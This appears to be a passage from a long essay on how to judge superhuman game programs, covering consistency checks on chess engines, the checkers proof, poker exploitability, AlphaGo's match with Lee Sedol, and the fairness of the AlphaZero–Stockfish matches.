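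In all these cases, someone knew the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in positions where nobody knows it. They gave an engine two positions that must have the same value by the rules of chess. If the engine evaluated them differently, at least one of the evaluations had to be wrong.

They used four checks. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result. Playing the engine's recommended move shouldn't change it either, apart from small adjustments as the game nears its end. Giving each side the other's position makes no difference to the player whose turn it is. And if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, because every other piece moves the same way in all directions.

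Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation and scored the position from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The researchers took 400,000 positions from a database of real games for three of the checks. Master games rarely produce positions without pawns, so they randomly generated 200,000 of them for the fourth check.

| Check | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting the board | 0.6% | 0.09% |
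| Playing the recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move differed by that much in about 120 of the 400,000 positions. In one position from a master game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force mate.

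More search made Leela's failures rarer, but by a smaller factor than the increase in search. When Leela examined eight times as many positions, Fluri and colleagues found 3 to 6.6 times fewer failures. If that trend continued, making the failures a hundred times rarer would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

The team then replaced the random pawnless positions with ones that an algorithm had bred to make Leela give inconsistent evaluations. With 1,600 positions per evaluation, differences above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of the random cases and in 0.08% to 0.2% of the bred ones over three runs. Differences above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%. The algorithm was good at finding the rare, severe errors that would hurt someone relying on a single evaluation.

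They also found failures of every kind in Stockfish, although most of its evaluations were consistent. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and others have tried it on Stockfish since. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies the idea to language models that evaluate chess positions, describes an early set of these tests and a repetition with deeper searches, positions from real games and several versions of the engine. Stockfish was much more consistent in the repetition. So a rate of contradictions measured with a quick search on artificial positions is weak evidence about an engine that a player leaves running for an hour on his own game.

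A contradiction proves that at least one of the engine's two answers is wrong, but not which one. Consistency proves even less, because a program that called every position a draw would pass all four checks and still be useless.

Players who analyse with engines can run one of these checks by playing the recommended move and watching whether the score holds. Correspondence players, who may use engines, have days for each move to do this properly. They now contribute mainly by choosing which lines to analyse overnight and noticing when a large advantage can't be turned into a win. They can also ask a second engine, but agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence than it appears. Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so Stockfish may have learned some of Leela's mistakes.

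## Checkers and poker: games in which the worst case can be calculated

Chess tablebases give exact results only for positions with a few pieces. For checkers, a simpler game on the same board, researchers at the University of Alberta worked out the exact result from the starting position. They proved that a player who follows their program's strategy can't lose to anyone.

Before the proof, the only evidence of how strong their program Chinook was came from its record in play, as with Deep Blue. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later co-wrote the analysis of Kasparov's 1997 match, started the project in 1989. According to IEEE Spectrum, Chinook combined a library of grandmasters' openings, a database of endgames and a search that looked a certain number of moves ahead. Its main rival was the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their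 title match in 1992, withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) states that Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996, but that the unfinished match had left it unclear whether Chinook was better than Tinsley.

### How the checkers proof works

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to store, so Schaeffer's team worked from both ends of the game. They built a database of the results of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, working backwards as chess programmers do for tablebases. They also searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached a position in the database. Players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and the lines reach the database early.

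The forward search could ignore most positions because proving that Black can at least draw requires only one good answer to each of White's moves. For Black's first move from square 9 to square 13, the search found a White reply that leads to a draw, so Black can't force a win with that move. It then showed that Black can at least draw against each of White's six other replies, so White can't force a win either. For each of Black's six other first moves, the team needed just one White reply that stops Black from winning. The search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one for every five million in the game.

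Checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Game theorists call the game weakly solved because a known strategy achieves this result from the starting position. A strong solution would give the right result for every legal position.

Unlike a record of wins, the proof covers every opponent, including one who knows the whole strategy in advance. It depends on the computers having made no important mistake in calculations that began in 1989. The team ran consistency checks, had some calculations independently verified, and compared the main lines with published human analysis, finding errors only in the human analysis. They still expected some sceptics, since some mathematicians had distrusted the 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem. A sceptic can at least repeat the calculation, which was not possible with Deep Blue's match.

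The proof doesn't guarantee a win, even when the opponent makes a losing mistake. The stored lines may not include the winning reply, so a player who relied on them alone might only draw with a beginner.

### Exploitability

In poker the players hide their cards. Someone who always bet with good cards and never with bad ones would soon give them away, so good players vary their actions at random, and a strategy is a set of probabilities. No strategy can guarantee the result of a single hand, but it can guarantee an average. Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy σ falls short of the best possible guarantee:

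exploitability(σ) = *v* − min over τ of *u*(σ, τ)

Here *u*(σ, τ) is the average amount σ wins against an opponent's strategy τ, and *v* is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. The best response to σ is the opponent's strategy that minimizes *u*. If one seat has an advantage, researchers average the figure over both seats.

Rock-paper-scissors makes a simple example, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Its value is 0, because the players have the same options. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each:

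| Opponent | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixed the three moves would get a weighted average of these gains, so no opponent can do better than always playing paper. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 a game.

A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. But if this player met one with a serious weakness, they would break even on average however long they played, so the match would not reveal the weakness.

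### Limit hold'em: an almost perfect strategy

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest version of poker that people play competitively. It has two players, and the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, each defined by the cards a player can see and the bets so far. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved it, and gave further results in an extended version (2017).

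Cepheus, the program built by Bowling's team, learned by playing against itself. After each pass through the game, it calculated for every decision how much more each action would have earned than the strategy it had used. The running total of these differences is the action's regret. On the next pass, it chose among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their totals. Earlier versions of the method let the totals fall far below zero, so an action that had done badly for a long time took many passes to be chosen again. Bowling's team stopped the totals at zero, so an action could be chosen again as soon as it became useful. The computation took 1,579 passes and 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

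The team then calculated that the best response to the finished strategy would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. They had tested the calculation on small games and on simple strategies whose exploitability others had worked out independently.

Since 0.986 isn't zero, they needed a reason to call the game solved. They imagined someone who plays the best response without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of a single hand varies with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could hide a small average loss even over a lifetime:

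Hands = 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61 million

Threshold = 1.64 × 5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

A strategy whose exploitability is below this threshold has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead of its worst possible opponent after all those hands. The team rounded the threshold to one thousandth, and Cepheus's exploitability was just below that. A human lifetime is an arbitrary standard, and the loss would probably be detectable if a computer played a hundred times as many hands. The exploitability figure doesn't depend on which standard is used.

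Bowling and colleagues also measured older programs, both against their best responses and in a million pairs of hands against Cepheus. The figures are losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Against best response | Against Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
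| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but an opponent using the best possible strategy against it would have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is nearly five times the 50 that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did, though the difference is just within the margin of error. Match results would not have shown that its exploitability had risen by two-thirds. Its builders had solved the game in separate fragments, which let them model it in more detail but gave no guarantee about the whole.

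Cepheus also did well against people, although it wasn't designed to exploit their mistakes. Among visitors to its website who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, some actions lose money against a perfect strategy even if it makes no attempt to exploit them, and people choose those actions.

### No-limit hold'em: strong programs with large weaknesses

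In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Programmers in the 2010s solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, their programs looked up the simplified situation closest to the real one. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were so evenly matched that the margin in each match between them was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

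Nobody could calculate their exploitability exactly, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated it with a simple method called local best response. It requires access to the program's strategy. After each of the program's actions, the method asks how likely the program would have been to take that action with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and updates the probability of each pair. It then picks the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. If there is no bet to match, the expected gain from betting *a* chips is

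*f* · pot + (1 − *f*) · [*w* · (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*) · *a*]

where *f* is the chance that the program folds, and *w* is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the method considers betting 10 more. If the program would fold 60% of the time and the bettor would win 30% of the remaining hands, the bet gains 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 chips. If checking would win the pot 40% of the time, it gains only 4, so the method bluffs.

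Each program they tested lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to this method, while a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75. Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 competition, lost about 4.02. Act1, which came third, lost only about 3.3, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. The winner wasn't tested because its builders couldn't take part in time. The method won heavily even when it used only bet sizes that the programs had prepared for, so most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical.

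These figures are lower bounds, because local best response is a legal way to play and the best possible opponent must win at least as much. But a poor result for the method doesn't show that a program is safe. When the method could bet from the first round, it won only 763 thousandths per hand from Slumbot, because it made large bets too early. When it had to wait until the third round to bet, it won 3,763. Against another program, which distinguished every hand but was built with few bet sizes, the method lost 536, while a full best response using the same bet sizes would have won 90. When the method could use more bet sizes, it won 2,403.

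In January 2017, soon after these tests, the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em. Its builders called it superhuman, and the match is good evidence that it outperformed strong human players. Lisý and Bowling had not tested Libratus, so their figures don't measure its exploitability. The match doesn't set an upper limit on its exploitability either, because the professionals saw only its bets and the cards it had to show, while local best response uses a program's exact probabilities. Polaris had already beaten professionals in the limit game despite having a large weakness.

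### Why Go and chess allow only a lower bound

A computer may have to go through the entire game to calculate exploitability exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions at between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. At a trillion positions a second, going through 10⁴⁰ would take about 3 × 10²⁰ years. A search that examined only one position in five million, as the checkers search did, would still take about 60 trillion years. Go has far more positions than chess, around 10¹⁷⁰.

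Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat the program under test, as Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) did in *Approximate Exploitability*. If the program no longer changes, only the opponent is learning, so ordinary training methods apply. Their opponent combined a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does, but predicted the program's replies with the program's own policy network. If training found a best response, its winnings would equal the program's exploitability. Any other opponent wins less, so the measured winnings are again a lower bound.

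In the first tests, on seven small games where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the method found at least 94.9% of it each time. It did much worse in no-limit hold'em, where it won 1.259 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response, with well-chosen settings, had won more than three times as much from the original.

For Go, the team trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. The first version won only 23.25% of its games against the second, which makes it about 207 Elo points weaker. But opponents trained to exploit each version won about 20% of their games against the first and 40% against the second. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the weaker player was less exploitable. This is plausible, but the win rates give only lower bounds on exploitability, and a better attack could reverse the order.

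A better attack did raise the figures. The team trained an opponent against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then continued with 10, 50 and so on up to 800. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which describes a separate attack on the Go program KataGo, gives the resulting win rates as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move. It estimates that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 65% win rate with both colours means that AlphaZero's exploitability is at least 0.3, out of a maximum of 1. Without the gradual training, the team's best estimate of the worst case would have been a win rate of 20% or 40%.

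## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol in 2016: move 37 and move 78

Chess engines had permanently overtaken the best human players by 2006, but Go professionals could still beat every program for almost another decade. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. All stones have the same value, so programmers could not begin evaluating a position by counting material, as they did in chess. The best programs needed a four-stone head start to beat top professionals. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, reports that Rémi Coulom, who developed Monte Carlo tree search, guessed in 2014 that a win without a head start might take ten more years.

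In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul that March.

### What the experts expected

Lee expected to win 5–0, or perhaps 4–1, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). He had looked at the program's games against Fan and thought it played like a top amateur. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on checkers, also expected Lee to win, while Hajin Lee, a professional and an official of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win.

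The experts had good reasons to expect Lee to win. Fan was much weaker than Lee, yet he had won two of five faster, unofficial games against the program. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes AlphaGo's play in October as familiar, with standard openings, cautious moves and some visible mistakes.

But the program that played Lee had trained for five more months. DeepMind's 2017 paper on a later version, AlphaGo Zero, gave the program that played Fan an Elo rating of 3,144 and the one that played Lee a rating of 3,739. At those ratings, the older version would be expected to score about three points in a hundred games against the newer one. Lee may have judged the games he saw quite accurately, but they were played by the older, much weaker version.

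AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, and move 37 was a shoulder hit. This is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players usually use it against a stone on the third line from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. By conventional teaching this was a bad exchange, because Lee could extend along the fourth line and take a wide strip of territory underneath, worth more than Black's influence over the centre.

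Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated in English, called move 37 a very strange move, and his co-host Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player had heard that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying.

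Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that Fan Hui, who was there as a judge, first found move 37 odd but quickly changed his mind and kept calling it beautiful. Fan had by then lost to AlphaGo and spent months advising DeepMind, so he had more reason than most to look for a purpose in the move.

By the end of the day, some observers saw a reason for move 37. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, the Go programmer Kierulf (2016) explained that the shoulder hit made sense of two of AlphaGo's earlier moves, 15 and 29, and that Black even ended up with ten points of territory there. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead in the game, according to *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, a 2016 report in the American Go E-Journal. He later said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

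### One in ten thousand

Google, DeepMind's owner, announced after the match that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". According to Google Arts & Culture, the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo's policy network had first learned to predict human moves from some 30 million positions, and it gave move 37, on the fifth line, a probability of about 0.0001.

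The "human" in the estimate is an imitation of the players in the training data, who were mostly strong amateurs playing online, so a professional with two hours on the clock might choose differently. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the move is good. A pointless stone in the corner could have had the same probability, and Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 two games later.

Such moves are less rare than they sound. The board had about 325 empty points at move 37. If 100 of them each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played, a human would play one of them about once in every hundred turns.

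KataGo, a free Go program that is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 and learned without human games, provides better evidence about the move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's top choice was to make one exchange of moves elsewhere first and then play the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned by a similar method, so it could share a misjudgment with AlphaGo, but that misjudgment would not have come from shared training games.

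The claim that move 37 won the game is harder to support. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and has told this story many times, calls the move decisive in his tenth-anniversary retrospective, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. But AlphaGo chose its later moves with that stone already on the board, so it is not surprising that they made use of it. If Lee was right that he had never been ahead, AlphaGo might well have won with an ordinary move at 37.

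### Giving up points to be safer

Later in the same game, commentators thought AlphaGo was making obvious mistakes. Move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. AlphaGo often played this way when it was ahead, giving up a few points for no visible reason.

AlphaGo's training scored every game as a win or a loss, so winning by half a point counted the same as winning by fifty. The Wikipedia article repeats an example from one of AlphaGo's creators. If one move has an 80% chance of leading to a 20-point win and another has a 99% chance of leading to a win by a point and a half, AlphaGo plays the second.

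Human professionals also play safely when ahead, but they can't tell a 97% chance of winning from a 99% chance and usually keep the extra points as insurance against a later slip. People judge who is winning by counting territory, so each point AlphaGo gave away looked like progress for Lee, when it could mean the game was nearly over. The professional An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better understood as "a declaration of victory".

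For the same reason, the final margin is weak evidence of how close a game was. In 2017, AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this doesn't show that Ke nearly won.

### Move 78

Lee had already lost the match by the fourth game. Playing White, he let AlphaGo build up a large area in the centre and then tried to break into it. Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* notes that AlphaGo had held a strong position until then. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, Lee's attack worked, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

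Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but only came to that realisation at move 87. He then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". One loss would not refute a 70% estimate, since it allows for three losses in ten. It is worrying that the estimate stayed high for so long. AlphaGo chose its moves at 79, 81, 83 and 85 while its value network still favoured Black, even though the whole position was visible.

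DeepMind's figure of one in ten thousand for Lee's wedge partly explains this. As with the mate that Leela later missed in a chess puzzle, the policy network's low probability would have kept the search from examining the wedge much before it was played. But by move 79 the wedge was on the board and AlphaGo could use all its thinking time on the new position, so the low probability can't explain why it still found the wrong answer. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that members of the DeepMind team were trying to understand the error over breakfast with Redmond the next morning.

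David Silver, who led the team, later called errors of this kind "delusions", in which the program would misjudge a position and go on misjudging it for many moves. His description fits the failure well but doesn't identify what in the position caused it.

### Should the wedge have worked?

Right after the game, Redmond told American Go E-Journal (2016) that move 78 was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win. By the next day, he had reviewed the game and was convinced that the move didn't actually work.

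Other professionals disagreed about whether the wedge worked. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), an amateur reported that Kim Myungwan and Hajin Lee could not make it work against correct replies, while Gu Li had called it divine. Other participants had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie found variations that favoured Lee Sedol. One of them objected that the professionals' videos had not covered Black's reply at L10, which he thought was stronger.

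Players who have since checked the position with stronger programs generally agree with Redmond and think Black could have kept the lead with the right reply. Lee seems to agree, as he told the news agency Yonhap in 2019 that his win had come from a bug in the program's response to a tricky move. But the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun noted in March 2026 that people still consider move 78 a divine move.

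The wedge could be an excellent choice even if it fails against perfect play. Lee was behind and would probably have lost slowly with a sound, quiet move, so he needed a complicated position in which AlphaGo might go wrong. He found one under time pressure and without access to the program. A DeepMind developer had said that the same version would play the whole match, but Lee could not do it again, and AlphaGo won the fifth game.

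### From one match to everyday use

A score of 4–1 is weak evidence of superiority. If two players are equally strong and can't draw, a given player has a 6/32, or 19%, chance of winning at least four games out of five.

Much stronger evidence followed at the turn of 2017, when a new version played top professionals on Go servers under an anonymous account and won 60 games without a loss. By the rule of three, its chance of losing such a game was at most 3/60, or 5%. But the games were fast, which favours a computer, and the professionals had no chance to study their opponent for weaknesses. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 at a slower pace.

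Ke had already begun to copy AlphaGo. He opened the first game by taking a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge, a move that was rare among professionals but that AlphaGo often played (Hassabis and Silver, 2017, *AlphaGo's next move*). After the match, DeepMind retired the program from competition and published 50 of its games against itself. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo had made players feel freer and that no move was impossible any more.

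Professionals soon had strong programs of their own to train with. At a March 2026 event in the hotel where he had lost, Lee said that competing against AI had given way to "an era of collaboration", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. He thought AI could make the game easier to learn.

### Did people get better at Go?

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues tried to measure the effect on human play. They analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the win rate after the human's move with the win rate after KataGo's own choice. A smaller gap gave the move a higher score on their quality index.

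The quality of play had changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. The researchers counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence nobody in their records had played before.

Novel moves improved the most. The following scores come from Shin and colleagues' regression, which allows for differences between players and between stages of the game. They are relative to an ordinary move before the arrival of superhuman programs:

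| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional who tried something new usually paid for it. Afterwards the penalty had almost disappeared.

The team found evidence that players did more than memorise what programs recommend. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, by which point almost every game had reached a position that was new to the players. Replies improved even right after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would not help.

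Professionals learned from programs like KataGo, and KataGo was also used to score their moves, so a higher score shows only that people now play moves KataGo rates highly. Those moves are better Go only where KataGo is right, which it usually is, judging by how easily such programs beat people. The scores would not reveal a mistake that KataGo shares with the programs professionals learned from, and KataGo was later found to misjudge circular groups of stones badly. Human ratings can't show whether play has improved either, since they only compare players with each other.

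### What the surprise was worth

Experts mistook AlphaGo's moves 37 and 167 for errors, and many mistook Lee's wedge at move 78 for a sound refutation. Kasparov had made similar errors about Deep Blue, but he was playing against the clock, while the commentators in Seoul could try out variations as they talked.

An expert's disapproval of a program's move is still evidence that the move is bad, but the stronger the program already seems to be, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts object to 60% of a program's bad moves and 3% of its good ones. If one move in ten is bad, then out of 1,000 moves they will object to 60 bad ones and 27 good ones, so 69% of their objections are right. If only one move in a hundred is bad, they will object to 6 bad moves and about 30 good ones, so only 17% of their objections are right.

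In January 2016 the experts reasonably thought they were in the first situation, but by the end of game 2 they were probably in the second. They could tell very little from the position at move 37 about which situation they were in. Fan Hui admired the move early, but most experts accepted it as good only after AlphaGo had won, and they could not check it independently until stronger programs could analyse it.

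In game 4, after AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning collapsed, it played a string of moves between 87 and 101 that the commentators correctly thought were terrible. Someone who had learned from game 2 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong to trust these.

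## AlphaZero against Stockfish: was the 2017 match fair?

When DeepMind turned from Go to chess, its researchers tested AlphaZero against Stockfish instead of a human champion, and they chose the settings for both sides. Silver and colleagues reported in their December 2017 preprint that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 and drew 25 with White, and won 3 and drew 47 with Black.

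In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected leading grandmasters' first reactions. Fabiano Caruana didn't think any other engine had been so dominant. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that in most of the games he had seen, Stockfish's evaluation showed nothing wrong for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning. Levon Aronian was excited but unsure about the match conditions, and chess programmers were soon arguing about them.

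### Luck could not explain the score

AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100. The Elo formula turns this into a lead, and the spread of the results gives a range around it:

Elo lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.64/0.36) ≈ 100

Variance = (28 × 1² + 72 × 0.5²)/100 − 0.64² ≈ 0.050

Standard error = √(0.050/100) ≈ 0.022

95% range = 0.64 ± 1.96 × 0.022, or about 0.596 to 0.684

AlphaZero's result corresponds to a lead of between 68 and 134 Elo points. If the programs had been equally strong, each would have had an even chance of winning any decisive game, and the chance of AlphaZero winning all 28 would have been about 1 in 268 million.

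The range is somewhat too narrow because the games were not independent. In two of the ten games printed in the preprint, the programs reached the same position after White's 16th move, and Stockfish lost both. But even if only ten of the 28 wins were independent, an equal opponent would lose all ten less than once in a thousand tries. AlphaZero was clearly stronger under the match conditions, so the critics objected to those conditions.

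### Time and memory

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers that the results were "not particularly meaningful" by themselves. He objected that both programs had exactly one minute for every move. An engine normally divides a fixed amount of time among its moves, and Stockfish's developers had worked hard on making it identify critical moments and spend longer on them, which was useless under this time limit. Romstad also objected that the Stockfish version was a year old, that it ran on more threads (parallel strands of its search) than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash tables were far too small.

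A chess engine stores positions it has already searched in a hash table, so it needn't search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. DeepMind gave Stockfish a 1 GB hash table for 64 threads. At 70 million positions a second and about ten bytes per position, Stockfish could fill the table in under two seconds and would then have to overwrite old entries. In *Alpha Zero*, a forum user called BB+ was impressed by the result but thought such a small hash table deserved serious criticism in a scientific paper.

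Another user, fastgm, tried to measure how much limited memory weakened Stockfish. In *AlphaZero Chess test*, fastgm played Stockfish 8 with 16 GB against the same engine with 512 MB, at one minute a move. The version with more memory won three games, lost one and drew 96, a lead of 7 Elo points. With so few decisive games, the 95% range runs from about −7 to 21. A reply in the thread pointed out that 512 MB on fastgm's older computer was a milder restriction than 1 GB on DeepMind's faster one, so limited memory could have weakened Stockfish more in the real match.

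A third user had claimed that a fixed time per move "destroys" Stockfish's search, because extra memory helped it only when it could manage its own time. Adam Hair ran longer tests and found that memory did help more when Stockfish managed its own time, but not by enough to support the claim.

### The missing opening book

Neither Stockfish nor AlphaZero had an opening book of prepared moves in the 2017 match. But Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, told Klein that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training (*Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*). He thought a top engine with a good book would have been a fairer opponent. Two of the printed games reached the same position, and Stockfish lost both. This supports Kaufman's view, since a book could have steered Stockfish away from that position.

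The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" for the same reason. He still expected AlphaZero to win without the handicap, but by a smaller margin. He said that God himself could not beat Stockfish "75 percent of the time with White" unless the engine was handicapped. AlphaZero did score 75% with White, but by winning half of those games and drawing the other half.

Forum users disagreed about how much the combined handicaps mattered. In the thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Kai Laskos called them "almost irrelevant", and another participant replied that fixing them all might raise Stockfish by 100 points. Laskos then ran an experiment, described in *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, in which a newer version of Stockfish, with 12 seconds a move, stood in for AlphaZero. The stand-in was much stronger than a Stockfish with very little memory. When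 Laskos gave the weaker side an opening book and a sensible amount of memory, the stand-in won only three games, lost two and drew 35. He concluded that Romstad's complaints were "not that groundless", though he suspected that the book exaggerated the change because it was designed to do well against Stockfish. Another user replied that points Stockfish gained against Stockfish might not carry over to a completely different opponent.

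### Unequal hardware

AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, which a 2017 laptop could not have done. Nakamura was wrong when he told Doggers that AlphaZero was using "the Google super computer" and that Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop.

The Register's *Checkmate* made a related mistake when it reported criticisms by José Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. It contrasted Stockfish's 64 threads with more than 5,000 TPUs, but DeepMind used those chips for training, not in the match. The number of training chips does undermine the headline claim that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of learning, which Romstad called highly misleading. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

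Camacho-Collados also noted that engines in the TCEC championship all used the same processor. That rule works for similar engines, but Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero makes little use of an ordinary processor. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". Organisers could give both sides hardware of equal price or equal power consumption, but the two rules might favour different programs.

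### The rerun of 2018

A year later, DeepMind published new matches in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The matches used the time control and Stockfish configuration from the 2016 TCEC superfinal. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) gives the memory and tablebases used.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
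|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processor | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | none reported | yes |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead (95% range) | 100 (68 to 134) | 52 (44 to 60) |

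ChessBase, a chess publisher, reported that the rerun had "roughly the same result" and printed a lead of 104 Elo points, without a calculation. A lead of 104 would require a score of 64.5%. The main match, which McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gives as 574.5 to 425.5, works out at half that:

Elo lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255) ≈ 52

The figure of 104 fits the 2017 match much better than the new one, but ChessBase attached it to the new one.

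So the lead had halved. Nakamura had been right to expect the same winner by a smaller margin, and Romstad had been right that normal conditions would produce more draws. But the 48-point drop does not isolate the effect of the handicaps, because slower games give both programs time to avoid mistakes, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero. AlphaZero still won 155 of the 161 decisive games in the rerun.

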